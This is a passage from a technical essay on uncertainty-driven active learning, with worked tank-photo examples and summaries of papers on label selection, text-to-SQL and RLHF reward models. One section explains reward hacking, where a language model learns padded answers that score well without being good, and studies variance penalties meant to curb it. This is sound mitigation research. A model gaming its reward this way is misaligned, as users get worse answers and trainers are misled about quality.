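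Hoang, Low and colleagues (2014), in *Nonmyopic ε-Bayes-Optimal Active Learning of Gaussian Processes*, object to the separate exploration phase. With a limited budget, it is unclear when to stop exploring, and a method designed for the worst case tends to explore too much. They score each possible question by its immediate information plus the expected value of all later questions, which includes the benefit of knowing the kernel better. The possible answers form a continuum, so they sample a finite number and prove that the resulting plan comes within any chosen margin of the optimum. Their method did better than earlier ones on small budgets. But with 100 candidate inputs and 10 sampled answers to each, looking three questions ahead produces a billion branches, so they also developed a version that can stop at any time.

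A compromise that needs less computation is to plan the best fixed batch, use one of its inputs, and plan again after seeing the result. *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) takes this approach. The paper calls it "an interesting open question" how far the fixed batch's value falls below that of an adaptive plan.

Labels can also matter with a fixed kernel if the goal is to estimate something other than the function itself. Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, choose which cases to label in order to estimate how accurate an existing model is. One of their examples is a diagnostic system that developers have tested only on patients whom doctors had already decided to screen. If the model predicts c at an input where the true value has mean m and variance v, the variance of its squared error is 2v² + 4v(m −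 c)². In the example with training inputs at 0.2 and 0.8, v(0.5) is 0.352 whatever the labels are. But for a model that predicts 0 there, the variance of the squared error is 0.25 if the labels are −1 and +1, and 1.86 if both are −1. Which case is best to ask about therefore depends on the labels, because they change the mean. Mittal and colleagues simulate possible answers before choosing a batch, and even looking only one step ahead did substantially better than common rules for choosing labels. They also found it difficult to keep a deep-learning model's uncertainty accurate as labels accumulate.

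### A test on database queries

*Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (Pourhabib, 2026) tested whether choosing questions by variance is better than simpler ways of spreading them out. The system uses a language model to translate questions in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model does better if its prompt includes similar questions with correct SQL. Experts have to write those examples by hand, so the problem is choosing which questions to give them.

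Pourhabib used a Gaussian process to describe how well the language model handles each kind of question. The score for a candidate question x is 1 + v(x)/s²(x), where s²(x) is an estimate of how unreliable an annotation of x would be. The score favours questions that are unlike those already annotated and likely to get a reliable answer. Pourhabib notes that the labels don't appear in the score and can affect the choice of questions only if someone uses them to refit the kernel or the noise. He therefore calls the method a sequential experimental design "rather than a label-adaptive active learner".

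One pool contained 477 questions about a company's supply chain, split across seven domains, with 350 in one domain. The other contained 1,992 questions from the public benchmark BIRD, covering seven databases. Each run started with five annotated questions from one domain and added five at a time until there were 50. The full method allowed at most one question per domain in each batch, as long as enough domains remained. The table shows the average share of six SQL clauses that the language model then got right.

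| How the system chose questions | Supply chain | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.514 | 0.701 |
| Farthest from those already annotated | 0.532 | 0.700 |
| At random within each domain | 0.545 | 0.721 |
| By the Gaussian process score within each domain | 0.543 | 0.720 |

Choosing at random within each domain worked as well as using the Gaussian process. Without the limit per domain, choosing by the Gaussian process score could do worse than choosing at random. In a simulation on the supply-chain pool, performance outside the starting domain was 0.535 with the unrestricted score, 0.568 with random choice, and 0.690 with the score and the limit. The unrestricted method had asked most of its questions about the largest domain.

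Pourhabib then specified tests in advance for conditions in which the score might still help, such as small budgets and large batches. None showed a reliable advantage after correction for the number of tests. In one further experiment, the score did better than random choice within domains (0.603 to 0.569), but there were only three runs, and Pourhabib doesn't treat the difference as established.

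In the main supply-chain test, only two domains were left in the pool, so the limit determined two of every five choices. The only method in the study that learned from the answers was a classifier that requested annotations for the questions it was least sure about. In a simulation on the supply-chain pool, it covered the domains about as slowly as random choice, and Pourhabib left it out of the tests with the language model. Still, the result fits the mathematics, since a label-free score is only one way to spread out questions, and others may work better. The domain labels contained information that the kernel lacked. Similarly, someone who suspected that weather might matter could group tank photographs by tank type and weather and request one label from each group. The first round would then include a Soviet tank photographed in cloudy weather, without any variance calculation, but only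 because a person had thought of weather.

### Informative questions and answerable ones

A system can read the labels, choose the most informative question according to its own hypotheses, and still learn the wrong concept. Suppose it classifies tank pictures by brightness alone. It has seen the label +1 at brightness 1 and −1 at brightness −1, and treats every threshold in between as equally likely. Any picture with brightness 0 is then maximally informative, whatever it shows. The system might therefore generate random pixels at that brightness and ask a person whether they show a Soviet tank.

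The person doesn't know why the system is asking and answers no. The system infers that the threshold is above 0 and asks about another field of pixels at 0.5, then one at 0.75. After three answers of no, it has learned that a Soviet tank needs a brightness above 0.75. Each answer provides one bit about the threshold, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide, but the questions only help locate the boundary of a concept that nobody meant.

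The outcome is better if the system also considers the rule "the label is the tank type" and gives it half the prior probability. That rule predicts a no for every field of random pixels, while each no rules out half the remaining brightness thresholds. After three such answers, the odds are eight to one in favour of tank type. One picture of a Soviet tank under cloud would have been enough to decide between tank type and brightness, and the person would have understood the question.

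Allowing for unreliable answers doesn't stop the system from asking about random pixels. Pourhabib's score gives less weight to questions with noisy answers, but a person would say no to random pixels every time, so those answers would look reliable. Restricting the system to real photographs helps more. A person who noticed the two possible meanings would probably ask which one was intended, or show two pictures that differ only in the weather.

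### Training hypotheses to disagree

To ask such a question, a system needs both hypotheses, but ordinary ensembles often contain only one. An alternative is to train several models to fit the labels while rewarding them for disagreeing on a pool of unlabelled inputs. If two models fit every label but give opposite answers for a picture in the pool, the system asks a person about that picture.

In the tank example, let each model be a rule c + αt + βb that fits both training labels exactly, with c² + α² + β² at most 1 to limit its complexity. Under labelling A ("Is this a Soviet tank?"), c must be 0 and α + β must be 1. The two permitted rules that disagree most about the cloudy Soviet tank are the type rule (α = 1, β = 0), which predicts +1, and the brightness rule (α = 0, β = 1), which predicts −1. Under labelling B ("Does this contain a tank?"), c must be 1, which forces α and β to be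 0, so both models predict +1. The models therefore disagree only under A, as they should.

This success depends on the limit. If the sum of squares can be as large as 2, the predictions under B range from −0.41 to 2.41, so they can differ in sign. Rewarding disagreement tends to push the models as far apart as the limit allows, so someone still has to decide how strange a hypothesis may be.

The unlabelled pool matters just as much. If it contains only sunny Soviet and cloudy American tanks, models that fit the training labels agree on every picture in it, and the reward has no effect. If it contains other kinds of variation, the models may disagree about those instead. Suppose the pool consists of cloudy Soviet tanks without a watermark and sunny Soviet tanks with one. No training picture has a watermark, but each rule may also give the watermark a weight. Two models that maximise their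 average squared disagreement over the pool will differ about the weather only if cloudy Soviet tanks make up more than a third of it. Otherwise, they will differ about the watermark and agree about the weather. A larger set of models could cover both, but every irrelevant kind of variation in the pool increases the number needed.

Scimeca and colleagues tried this approach in the paper where their ordinary classifiers had all relied on the same features. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures with new combinations of features, and trained the classifiers to disagree on those pictures. Some classifiers then stopped relying on the dominant feature. This method doesn't need an existing set of unusual photographs, but the generator must be able to produce the combinations that matter.

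Taylor and colleagues likewise expect a learner to generate a picture of an American tank in the sun or, more realistically, to find one in a large unlabelled collection. They warn that most work on choosing questions assumes either that the hypotheses are very simple or that new inputs come from the same distribution as the available ones. If the Soviets learned about the classifier and began disguising their tanks, a collection made earlier wouldn't contain the relevant pictures.

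Taylor and colleagues also consider conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each input and guarantees that the set contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. An ambiguous input should often get more than one label. But the guarantee assumes that new and old examples are interchangeable, and this assumption fails for images of Soviet tanks in cloudy weather if the training set has none. They add that 95% is too low where a single error could do serious harm.

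### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers of language models also use uncertainty to make a model cautious when nobody is available to answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model may learn to produce answers that score well but aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. One countermeasure is to subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the reward model is uncertain about it.

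Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the penalty by imagining an adversary who can make the reward worse than expected but pays for departing from the reward model's distribution. The price is set by β, the same number that controls how strongly training keeps the language model close to its original version. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is

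μ − σ²/(2β)

The Gaussian assumption matters when β is small. Suppose eight members of an ensemble of ten give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it −1. With β = 0.1, the formula gives about −3, lower than any member's score, while the exact calculation for that ensemble gives −0.84.

One way to get σ² is to put a Gaussian prior on the weights of the reward model's last layer, as in the earlier formula for learned features. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this with about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people.

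The labels have very little effect on this variance. Each comparison affects it through the difference between the two answers' features and through how predictable the choice was. If people had made the opposite choice every time, with the features fixed, every answer's reward would change sign but the variance would be the same.

A small example shows what the penalty can do. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's quality q and its length l, and each weight has a standard Gaussian prior. Suppose also that in every comparison the preferred answer was better and longer by the same amount. The data determine that the two weights sum to 1, but not the value of each weight. The mean reward is (q + l)/2 and the variance is (q − l)²/2. The table uses β = 1.

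| Answer | Quality q | Length l | Mean reward | Variance | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Padded answer of no value | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Excellent short answer | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −2 |

Without the penalty, the padded answer beats the ordinary one. The penalty removes this advantage, as intended. But the excellent short answer gets the same penalty, because the variance depends only on how far quality and length are from their usual proportion. Asking a person to compare the padded answer with the excellent short one would show whether quality or length has the larger weight, so it would be better here than applying the penalty.

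If feature collapse leaves only the average of quality and length in the last layer, the penalty disappears, and the padded answer has a reward of 2 and no variance. The penalty also misses errors shared by the people making the comparisons. If they reliably prefer padded answers, the reward model will learn this preference from plenty of data and predict it with low variance. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it, and mention earlier evidence that members of an ensemble can fail in the same way.

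Some penalties depend explicitly on inputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features are far from those of answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning, relative to how much those features normally vary. This distance does not use preference labels directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward both where an ensemble disagrees and where annotators' judgments vary. The second discount uses the labels, but it measures how much people disagree about cases they have seen. In the quality-and-length example, the two weights could remain undetermined even if the annotators agreed on every comparison.

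*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that uncertainty penalties treat the symptoms, and that the underlying problem is the features reward models rely on. It proposes a model in which only a few features are active at a time. This is closer to the assumption that only one feature matters, which a single Gaussian process couldn't express in the tank example. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ensembles and Bayesian last layers, also suggests that features are important. It found that the model's size and starting point mattered most, and suggests that most earlier projects could have done better by starting from a model already tuned to predict rewards. It judges methods by their accuracy and calibration on a set of comparisons, which can reveal a failure to detect ambiguity only if the set includes answers on which rival concepts conflict.

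### Testing a score by changing the labels

The label-independence result suggests a direct test for any uncertainty score. The test is to retrain on the same inputs, with the labels changed so that two rival concepts no longer both fit, and check whether the ranking of the test inputs changes as those concepts predict.

The test inputs should include some on which the rivals conflict, such as the cloudy Soviet tank, and some that are unusual in a way that doesn't affect either rival, such as a sunny Soviet tank with a watermark. The cloudy Soviet tank should rank higher under labelling A than under labelling B, where neither rival fits.

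The next table compares two scores. The first is the variance from a mixture of three equally likely kernels, 1 + tt′, 1 + bb′ and 1 + zz′, where z is 1 for a picture with a watermark and 0 otherwise. The second is the posterior variance of a single Gaussian process whose kernel is the average of those three. The noise variance is 0.1.

| Score | Cloudy tank, A | Watermarked tank, A | Cloudy tank, B | Watermarked tank, B |
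|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of kernels | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| One average kernel | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Under A alone, both scores look successful because both rank the cloudy tank first. Changing the labels shows that only the mixture ranked it first because of the ambiguity.

Comparing rankings as well as values is important because changing the labels in a Student-t process multiplies all its variances by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. With many test pictures, a convenient summary is the probability that a randomly chosen conflicting picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unusual one. This probability should be close to 1 under the original labels and clearly lower under the new ones.

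Labelling B would be a poor choice for photographs, since a network can fit it by always answering yes. A better labelling would be whether the tank faces left or right, as long as neither tank type nor brightness predicts it, because the network would still have a real task to learn. Everything that normally depends on the labels, including the features and the hyperparameters, should be retrained from scratch.

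Two control runs help with interpretation. One retrains the network on the original labels with different random starting weights, to show how much its ranking changes by chance. The other changes only how the answers are coded, for example from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1, which should leave the ranking unchanged because the question is the same. The ensembles of random features would fail this second control, because their variance depended on how "American" was coded.

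An unchanged ranking can be correct. If every rule of the form c + αt + βb + γz is plausible, type and brightness can cancel out under B, and the cloudy Soviet tank is undecided under both labellings. The average kernel's ranking is then correct, and the mixture understates the uncertainty about that picture. So whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which concepts are plausible and what they predict.

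A changed ranking is weak evidence unless it changes in the predicted way. The variance of a network that learns only brightness under A also depends on the labels, but that variance is close to zero for the cloudy Soviet tank, where a question is needed. The test also covers only rival concepts that someone has thought of, and for those it would be easier to ask the person which one they meant. The test is mainly useful for checking a score on several known pairs of concepts before relying on it for unknown ones, though success on the known pairs doesn't guarantee success on the others.
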